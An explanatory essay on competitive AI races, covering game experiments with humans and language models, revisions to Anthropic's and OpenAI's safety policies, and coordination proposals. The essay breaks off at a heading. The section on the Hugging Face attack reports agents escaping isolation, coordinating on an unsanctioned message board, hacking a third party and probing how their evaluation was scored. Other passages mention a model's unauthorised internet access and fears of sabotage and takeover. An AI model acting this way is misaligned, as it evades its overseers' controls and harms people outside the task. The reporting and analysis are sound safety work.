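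Experiments on patent races, where players spend money to make a discovery first, had different results. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players tried hardest when they were tied and least when they were behind. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not too far behind, and that the gap between players mostly didn't affect investment in the way theory predicted.

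These results are compatible because the patent races measured effort and the other contests measured risk. A player who falls behind in a patent race can save money by giving up. In the AI race game, Unsafe is both cheaper and faster, so the risk of a setback is the only reason for a player who is behind to slow down. Real companies that fall behind might cut safety work, or they might decide that the race has become too expensive.

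### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, each against a copy of itself. The models differed from one another much more than the treatments with human players did.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
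| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

A seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, scored between the other two Gemini models. Some models' choices changed far more with the risk than people's did. Gemini-3-Flash played Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10%, but 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at 10% and almost never at 90%. GPT-5-nano, however, played Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time in all three treatments.

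GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but it doesn't necessarily play like a person. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games matched none of them. Most of the other models kept to a few patterns.

When the researchers told models that their company's executive liked risk rather than avoided it, Unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. How an AI system behaves in a race may therefore depend mainly on what its owner tells it to do.

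Pham and colleagues also ran races with more players, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model played Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals rose. Larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. This resembles the human pattern, but when the researchers told the model to be more willing to take risks, it played Unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last. Copies of a model that play Unsafe more often move faster, so they tend to end up in the lead.

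It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that isn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Retelling the same race as a different story raised its rate of Unsafe play from 0% to as much as 33%. Stronger models may well do better, but we can't tell from a model's choices alone whether it understood the risks.

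### Language models in stories about AI risk

GT-HarmBench, a benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, uses stories instead of a points game. They matched AI risks to standard games, had a language model write a scenario for each match, and kept 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Cobben and colleagues gave the scenarios to 15 models and recorded how often the models reached the best outcome for the two sides together.

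| Type of game | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Assurance game | 317 | 57% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. Cobben and colleagues suggest that the risk of a crash made models more likely to give way. That is plausible, but the scoring for chicken was also more generous, because it often counted an outcome as best when only one side gave way.

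In the assurance scenarios, the models missed the best outcome 43% of the time, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes that trust will be enough. They chose without communicating, as two rival laboratories might have to.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. A model could also do well in one game and poorly in another. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 18% in the prisoner's dilemma and 85% in the assurance game.

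Many models became more selfish when Cobben and colleagues made the game explicit. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories reduced the share of best outcomes by about 11 percentage points on average. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, models defected about 91% of the time. An AI system that cooperates in a story about weapons may therefore compete much harder when given the same decision as a table of gains and losses.

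Cobben and colleagues also tried changing the rules for six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, contracts increased crashes from 6% to 38%, because models often drove straight on when they predicted that the other side would swerve.

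### Harm to other people

None of these experiments tests the main worry about AI races, which is that competitors will endanger people who have no say. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players put only themselves at risk and could earn at most £5 in bonuses. The Norwegian students risked only their own chance of a prize. GT-HarmBench describes terrible harms to the public, but they are fictional, and its scores count only the two sides' payoffs.

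In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design a test of whether competition makes people behave less morally, and randomly divided 18,123 participants among the tests. On average, competition made behavior less moral by 0.09 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen competitor would behave less morally than a randomly chosen non-competitor only about 52% of the time.

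Results varied a lot between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten, so a single experiment, including any described here, is a poor guide to competition in general. Huber and colleagues also describe a well-known study in which people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when trading in a market than when deciding alone. The harm was real and fell on a third party, but later studies have questioned the finding.

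To test whether competition makes players more willing to put others at risk, researchers could add a bystander to Fernández Domingos and Han's race. The bystander would start with some money and make no choices. Half the players, chosen at random, would race against a rival. The others would play alone against a target score, set so that each choice gave them the same chance of winning the prize as it would against a rival. In each half, some players would lose their own earnings if they had a setback. The others would keep theirs, and the bystander would lose the same amount instead.

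When only the bystander can lose, a purely selfish player will always choose Unsafe, with or without a rival. Any Safe choice would therefore show concern for the bystander, and comparing Safe choices with and without a rival would show how much of that concern disappears in a race. If players varied as much as they did in the original experiment, researchers would need roughly 360 players in each condition, compared with 338 in the entire original analysis, to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.

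The setting could also be closer to professional life. In *Delegated Decision Making and Social Competition in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018), 965 finance professionals competed while investing for other people. A similar study could recruit AI developers and have a bystander lose money when they suffer setbacks. Researchers could raise the bystander's possible loss from £2 to £20 and £200 while keeping the prize the same. If the developers were no more careful with £200 at stake than with £2, it would suggest that competitors largely ignore how much harm they might do.

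## Whether AI companies have lowered safety to keep up with rivals

Evidence about real AI companies comes from what they release, what they promise in their safety policies and what goes wrong. Researchers can't test whether OpenAI or Google would be more careful without rivals, as they can with players in an experiment.

Critics often accuse AI companies of premature deployment, which means releasing or using a system before its developer can show that the safeguards are adequate. Internal use counts, because an AI agent can do damage from inside the company that built it. Whether a deployment was premature depends on the evidence the developer had at the time. The outcome alone doesn't settle it, because luck also affects whether harm follows.

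### Why outsiders can rarely tell

AI companies hold most of the evidence about whether they have lowered safety. As Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the public has learned about AI's risks mainly from the companies that build it. METR had unusual access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, including about eleven weeks with internal data and interviews with staff. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition can therefore lead a company to withhold the evidence that would show whether competition has made it less careful.

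Full access doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

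There is also no agreed test of whether safeguards are adequate. When Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its policy, it explained that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

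Even when a company has clearly acted too soon, blaming its rivals requires knowing what it would have done without them. That is hard to know for the chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in February 2023 Google and Microsoft announced competing chatbots within a day of each other. Microsoft's chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and the company soon limited the length of conversations. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that a Google manager had overruled a risk evaluation that found the company's chatbot, Bard, was not ready.

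Rivalry clearly affected the timing of launches. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google. But a company can want to launch before a rival without knowingly accepting weaker safeguards to do so. The Bard case comes closest to showing that a company accepted them, but the evidence is employees' accounts of a decision that others at Google may have seen differently.

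### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Safety policies are firmer evidence, because companies publish them and anyone can compare versions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safety because the others have.

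The promise to announce any change is valuable because using the clause should then leave a public record. The condition about overall risk is weaker because it becomes easier to satisfy when rivals are less careful. Judging each virus paper by how much danger it adds has the same flaw. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also sets a minimum that falls whenever the least careful company cuts its safeguards.

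OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September 2026, two weeks after the revision was announced, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to a new model, Astra. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

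Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has included an exception to account for rivals since the beginning, but the exception has grown. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the exception's earlier wording through the policy's footnotes.

| Policy | When the company may use weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Only in an "extreme emergency" |
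| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Make the case for regulation to the US government |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and add no meaningful risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whenever it lacks a clear lead and has no strong evidence that rivals have contained the risk | Publish an assessment of the risk and reasons for going ahead |

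In two and a half years, Anthropic made what it had described as an emergency exception the ordinary case for its most demanding safeguards. The wording of each version of the policy is documented, but judging how much rivalry explains the change requires considering the reasons the company gave and whether it had others.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have followed. Anthropic counts the policy as a success for the race to the top, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. But a company can adopt such a policy long before it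 has to give anything up to follow it.

Anthropic made several smaller changes before 2026. It extended the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, such as that frequent deadlines led to rushed evaluations and that the dangers came more from large numbers of users than from a few employees stealing a model. It did not mention rivals in its stated reasons, though someone could suspect that it was fitting its rules to its release schedule.

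The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the commitment to pause if the company can't keep risks acceptable. The company also moved its plan for security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The change weakened Anthropic's promises about future models but left the safeguards already in use in place.

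Anthropic's old policy had two thresholds for AI that automates AI research. If a model crossed the lower one, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder. Two weeks later, it removed the lower threshold and the requirement to produce an affirmative case. It had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its new models, but it no longer had to make the case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

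Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover the models it sells, as well as models it uses internally if those pose significant extra risks. If the company justifies going ahead partly by citing the dangers that rivals create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

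### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave rivalry as one of its reasons for changing its policy. The company describes a collective action problem in which others will go ahead anyway, so pausing alone would let "the developers with the weakest protections" set the pace. But Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because it expected to face careless rivals later, not in response to a particular one. This is much like a player in an assurance game who gives up on restraint after losing trust in the other side.

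Anthropic also gave other reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic would face these problems even without competitors, but it could then more easily wait for a solution.

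Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They think that Anthropic probably would not have paused under the old rules, and that admitting this openly is better than making a promise it would break. They also argue that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, because doing so could force a pause. Consistent with this argument, Anthropic declared in November 2026, after the pause commitment was gone, that it had met the threshold for automated research. But its models had also improved a great deal by then, so the policy change may have made little difference to the declaration.

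They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted attention from the public and perhaps from regulators, and keeping it would have been a convincing sign that the danger was real. A report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will neither attract that attention nor convince people of the danger. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation, as Amodei did later in the year.

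They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Its record on those goals is good so far. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one that Anthropic completed in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to build a method for finding ways around its safeguards, and the method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. This is useful work, but Anthropic chose the goal, did the comparison and announced the result.

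Anthropic's default level of safeguards also changed, which is less obvious but may matter more. Under the old policy, the company started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Under the new one, it starts from a lower level and must add stronger safeguards only if rivals have them or it has a clear lead. The two rules would give the same result if everyone knew what rivals were doing, but they differ when evidence about rivals is poor.

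As an invented example, suppose rivals have strong safeguards half the time, and Anthropic can tell whether they do in only 40% of cases. Under the old rule, Anthropic could lower its standard only when it knew that rivals had weak safeguards, so it would keep the high standard at least 80% of the time. Under the new rule, if it has no clear lead, it must meet the high standard only when it knows that rivals do, which is 20% of the time. Anthropic is likely to be unsure about rivals' safeguards often, because companies withhold safety evidence to avoid helping each other.

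### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to the policy sets out when competitors' behaviour would require Anthropic to hold back. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. The last row of the table below follows from the other two.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it must do |
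|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those who have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor lacks strong safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No required delay |

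In the first case, Anthropic would behave like the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, who uses a lead to be more careful. In the second, it would behave like a trusting player in an assurance game. In the remaining case, a close race against a careless rival, the company has promised only to use its judgement, and this is the case that worries people most about AI. Anthropic has also promised to try to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. That encourages companies to compete on low-cost safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't have to delay anything while it catches up.

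Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it made clear that it remained free to pause in circumstances the appendix doesn't cover. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company writes that it "would strongly consider" such a pause. The revisions also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews, but reduced the number of employees who must receive an unredacted risk report. Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

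The appendix soon became relevant. Zinner quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. That threshold is meant to match the definition of a highly capable model. Under the old policy, a comparable finding would have required the company to have stricter safeguards ready or pause, unless it used the exception that applied when rivals were careless. Under the new policy, the finding leads to more monitoring, security research and outside review. The policy would require a delay only if Anthropic also had a clear lead or strong evidence that its rivals were safe. American companies are so closely matched that a clear lead is hard to claim.

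### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability internally and, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, had reduced their safeguards to measure the full danger. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

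METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, which was a third party to the evaluation.

By the definition above, this looks like premature use of a system. So many agents could communicate despite their supposed isolation that OpenAI evidently had not shown that its controls worked. The failure alone doesn't prove premature use, because good safeguards sometimes fail. In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It presented this requirement as the start of a new era, which suggests that it had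 not previously held itself to that standard.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court could agree without deciding why the safeguards were inadequate.

Competition could be why a company postpones monitoring until something goes wrong. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power its work requires. If computing power were the only limit, a six-month project would take about five weeks longer. That is a serious loss when rivals are a few months apart, so a company in a race has a strong motive to put off the monitoring.

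But OpenAI could also have made an ordinary mistake. It was testing how dangerous the agents were, as a careful company should, and a company with no rivals might also have trusted a faulty barrier. In that case the attack resembles the unilateralist's curse more than a race, because OpenAI overestimated the safety of its experiment and somebody else suffered. OpenAI also accepted the burden of monitoring after the attack, when its rivals were as close as before, so competition had not made the precaution impractical.

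Competition can also lead to carelessness, because people in a hurry check less. Internal records, which the lawsuit could reveal, might show whether staff asked for stronger isolation or more monitoring, and whether managers refused because of a rival's schedule. Without those records, the role of competition is a guess, although the harm and the weak controls are well documented.

### Models and training that companies held back

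Companies sometimes delay valuable models voluntarily, so rivalry does not always lower safety. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software, which put defenders ahead of attackers. Epoch AI (2026) judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

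The policy Anthropic had rewritten in February did not formally require the restraint it showed in April. Version 3.0 has no threshold for hacking, and Williams and Freund note that it dropped an earlier reference to assessing cyber operations. A weaker written promise therefore does not reliably predict how a company will behave. But Anthropic may also have had a big enough lead to delay without falling behind.

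OpenAI twice paused some of its AI work after its agents had caused trouble. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed frontier training without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes several layers of protection, from isolating models during research to monitoring them after release.

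OpenAI also gave Astra a stricter rating than any of its earlier models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. A company determined above all to keep up with rivals would have been tempted to interpret the evidence more favourably. But OpenAI had reasons other than public safety to be strict. It had just suffered an embarrassing breach, and another could have led to lawsuits and new laws.

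Anthropic's decisions in November are harder to explain as damage control. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident caused the company's six-week delay in training its next models. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones.

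*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's October filing to go public, concluded that the company would not slow down alone. It also reported the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. About a month later, Anthropic briefly slowed down alone, which was more than it had led investors to expect. Amodei calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to avoid joining it.

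| What the company held back in 2026 | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of a model like Mythos Preview | About two months | A jump in hacking ability |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Announced a month after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access |
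| Anthropic: training of its next models | At least six weeks | A wish to improve security and alignment |

These cases rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which competitors never give up any speed for safety. They fit the models in which a company can delay for safety by as much as its lead over rivals. Each delay was shorter than the few months that typically separate American companies, so none required a company to fall far behind.

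## Agreements that would bind every actor

A delay much longer than those of 2026 would make a company lose its lead unless its rivals slowed down too, so a long slowdown needs rules that cover everyone. Such rules can make recklessness less profitable, make it easier to detect, or take away an actor's power to go ahead alone. They often have to do more than one of these, because a fine won't deter an actor that expects to escape it. In the two-company example with *p* = 0.2, a fine of more than 1 made testing the better choice against a careful rival. If regulators catch only a quarter of the companies that rush, the fine must be more than 4.

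### Fines and liability

A fine punishes a company for skipping tests, even if nothing goes wrong. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Either can deter a company tempted by the prize, but the amount required depends on how dangerous the company thinks its product is.

| Company's own estimate of *p* | Fine needed for rushing | Liability needed for a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | More than 1 | More than 5 |
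| 10% | More than 3 | More than 30 |
| 2% | More than 4.6 | More than 230 |

Liability is a weak deterrent for a company that thinks a disaster is unlikely, because the company also thinks it will probably never have to pay. A fine for skipping tests largely avoids this problem, because it applies whether or not a disaster happens. But a regulator must decide which tests to require, so its estimate of the danger replaces the company's, which helps only if the regulator's estimate is better.

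The figures in the table assume a careful rival. If the rival rushes, a company that correctly estimates *p* at 20% will prefer testing only if its liability is above 40, or four times the prize. Many companies could not pay that much, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court left to enforce payment. Liability is better suited to limited accidents, like the break-in at Hugging Face over which California is suing OpenAI.

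### Slowing the reckless or helping the careful

Companies can also penalise or reward one another. In Han and colleagues' model of a repeated race, a safe team can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. It can instead speed up another safe team by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

When unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and there are no incentives, safe play spreads only if the risk of disaster is above 78%. If safe teams give up all their own speed to cut an unsafe rival's from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, that threshold falls to 60%. If the penalty is severe enough to stop both teams completely, the threshold falls to 33%, which is also the risk above which the teams as a group do better by being safe.

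The fall to 60% comes from counting payoffs per round. The unsafe team still wins the prize, but it takes 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize adds less to each round. If teams cared only about their total payoffs, this penalty would change nothing. A penalty matters much more when it changes who wins. If a safe team lowers its own speed by 0.1 to lower its rival's by 0.7, it moves at 0.9 while the rival moves at 0.8, and it finishes first. Safe play then spreads however small the risk is, even where Han and colleagues think the teams would be better off taking the risk.

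Rewards have a different weakness, which is that a safe team can accept help without giving any. In one of the paper's examples, a safe team gives up 1.5 units of speed to make another safe team 3 units faster. Teams that reward each other can then displace unsafe ones once the risk is above 44%. But safe teams that only accept help do even better, so few teams keep offering rewards, and unsafe play can return.

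Han and colleagues conclude that penalties work better when the risk is known to be high, while rewards are safer when the risk is unclear, because rewards don't suppress useful risk-taking. This advice depends on their assumption that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. If it could also kill bystanders, uncertainty about the risk would be a poor reason to avoid penalties. A reward that makes careful companies faster also makes the technology arrive sooner, which is counterproductive if the aim is to gain time for safety research.

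### Sharing the prize

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to donate much of any enormous profits they make. Bova and colleagues add this clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues by having each firm pledge a share of the prize. Firms value donated money less than money they keep, but they get that value whichever firm wins.

Suppose two firms are at maximum enmity (*e* = 1), µ is 2, and all capabilities are public. Each firm values a donated prize at half as much as one it keeps. If both pledge half, winning is worth 0.75 and losing 0.25, compared with 1 and 0 without the pledges. The gap between winning and losing is now two thirds of the value of winning, so enmity is in effect 0.67. The other rows follow from the same formulas.

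| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 42% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 30% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 9% | 0.46 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

The firms gain from pledging to give away the whole prize, because without the pledge they would probably destroy or lose it. In this example, they gain as long as donating the prize is worth more than 29% as much to them as keeping it.

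A firm that knows it is ahead may also want to sign. Without a pledge, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 could reach a safety of only 0.3. If both firms pledge about 82% of the prize, it can be completely safe, and its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.59. A leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe gains nothing by signing.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm loses by signing first. This protects careful firms, but it also gives each firm a veto. A firm that honestly sees no danger in its own product will think it is giving up profits for nothing, and if it refuses to sign, the agreement fails for everyone.

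Holding the winner to its word is also a problem. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with powerful enough AI might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Sharing money also does little for rivals who mainly fear each other's power. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's share structure, the company's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity but can do so without losing the special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

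### Asking permission first

Licensing prevents a developer from acting alone by requiring approval before it trains or releases a system. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes advance approvals within each country and an international agency to monitor them, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. An agreement to control the spread of advanced chips would support both, because a country without the chips could not easily ignore the rules.

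Licensing helps even if the regulator is no wiser than the companies. In the five-actor example of the unilateralist's curse, someone takes the harmful action 58% of the time. If a regulator with equally good, independent judgement must also approve the action, the chance falls to about 9%, because a developer and the regulator must both make the mistake. However, the regulator also blocks a good action 16% of the time. Licensing also counters rivalry, because a company that must wait for approval has less reason to rush, though it may then put pressure on the regulator.

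The United States has taken a milder, voluntary approach. Newsday reported that an executive order signed in June 2026 lets the government check the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. Less than two weeks earlier, President Trump had called off a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead.

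### Threatening a rival's project

States have no regulator above them, but they can threaten each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or, if those fail, strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every such attempt would fail, no state would gain by making one.

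Katzke and Futerman treat the same possibility of attack as a reason not to race. A threat of sabotage is also dangerous when states can't see clearly what their rivals are doing. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence may use the same buildings and chips as ordinary AI research. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a secret bid this year, and that spies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no bid. Only about a third of alarms would then be real, and a state that attacked whenever it heard one would usually be attacking an ordinary project.

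This problem gets worse as more states become able to attack. If five states watch the same harmless project and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is 41%. This is the blocking form of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most frightened state decides whether the project is blocked. So deterrence may restrain a state that wants to win, but it adds to the danger from honest mistakes.

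### The statement of July 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a worldwide mechanism to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of competing companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

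The statement asks for the means to slow down later if that becomes necessary. It doesn't ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this is why so many people could sign, since they didn't have to agree on how great the danger is or whether it has arrived. A shared procedure can also work despite disagreement, because people who can't agree on the risk may still agree on who should judge it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that the wording was too soft, and doubted that security measures and oversight would help much once AI was improving itself in earnest.

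Support for the statement varied by company. By a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. He described Elon Musk's xAI as conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape its language.

Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. The petition's signatures fit an assurance game just as well, because in both games every player prefers everyone slowing down to everyone racing. Only in a prisoner's dilemma would a company break an agreement that it trusted its rivals to keep, and the signatures don't show whether a company would do so.

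### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further than the statement and argued that companies must slow down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, if equally misaligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

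His plan begins with embedded evaluators at every leading company. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify the other's compliance. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the general direction the same day. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, the only part of the plan it could adopt alone.

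### What embedded evaluators can verify

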